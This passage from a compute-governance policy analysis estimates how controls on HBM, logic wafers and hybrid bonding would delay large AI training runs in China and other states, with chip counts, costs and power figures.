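Controlling HBM begins to have some effect at 1e26 and above, but how much depends on the state. For 1e27, China would need about 820,000 chips like the 950PR, slightly more than Huawei's planned production for 2026, and about 41,000 wafers. An agreement limited to HBM would delay such a run by perhaps a year while the factories made enough chips. Inspectors could close the gap by also monitoring advanced logic wafers, because every HBM-free design in these estimates needs many of them, except those on older processes. They would need to monitor hybrid bonding too, in case stacked-DRAM chips like the DF1000 work as their maker claims.

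A limit on new HBM does not affect memory already inside chips, so an agreement would also have to register existing accelerators. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Roughly 190,000 of them could complete the 5e26 run in 100 days at 40% MFU, and twice as many could reach 1e27 in the same time.

Most states couldn't follow China's route, because they have no advanced logic factories or DRAM industry. They buy finished accelerators or cards, so a control on separate HBM stacks affects them only by changing how many HBM chips are on the market. If inspectors tracked every HBM accelerator but ignored graphics cards, a small state could still exceed the lower limits by buying graphics cards.

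The higher limits would strain most national budgets. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026. At that share, a country would need an economy of about $960 billion to pay for the $13.5 billion cluster in one year. On a small grid that supplies 10,000 gigawatt-hours a year, the run would also use 30% of the electricity for 100 days.

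A rich state with spare power, such as one of the Gulf monarchies, could bear both the cost and the energy penalty. It would still have to buy hundreds of thousands of processors from a foreign designer, and TSMC makes nearly all such processors. For these states, an agreement that tracks advanced processors would work whether or not the processors have HBM, and a separate control on HBM would add little.
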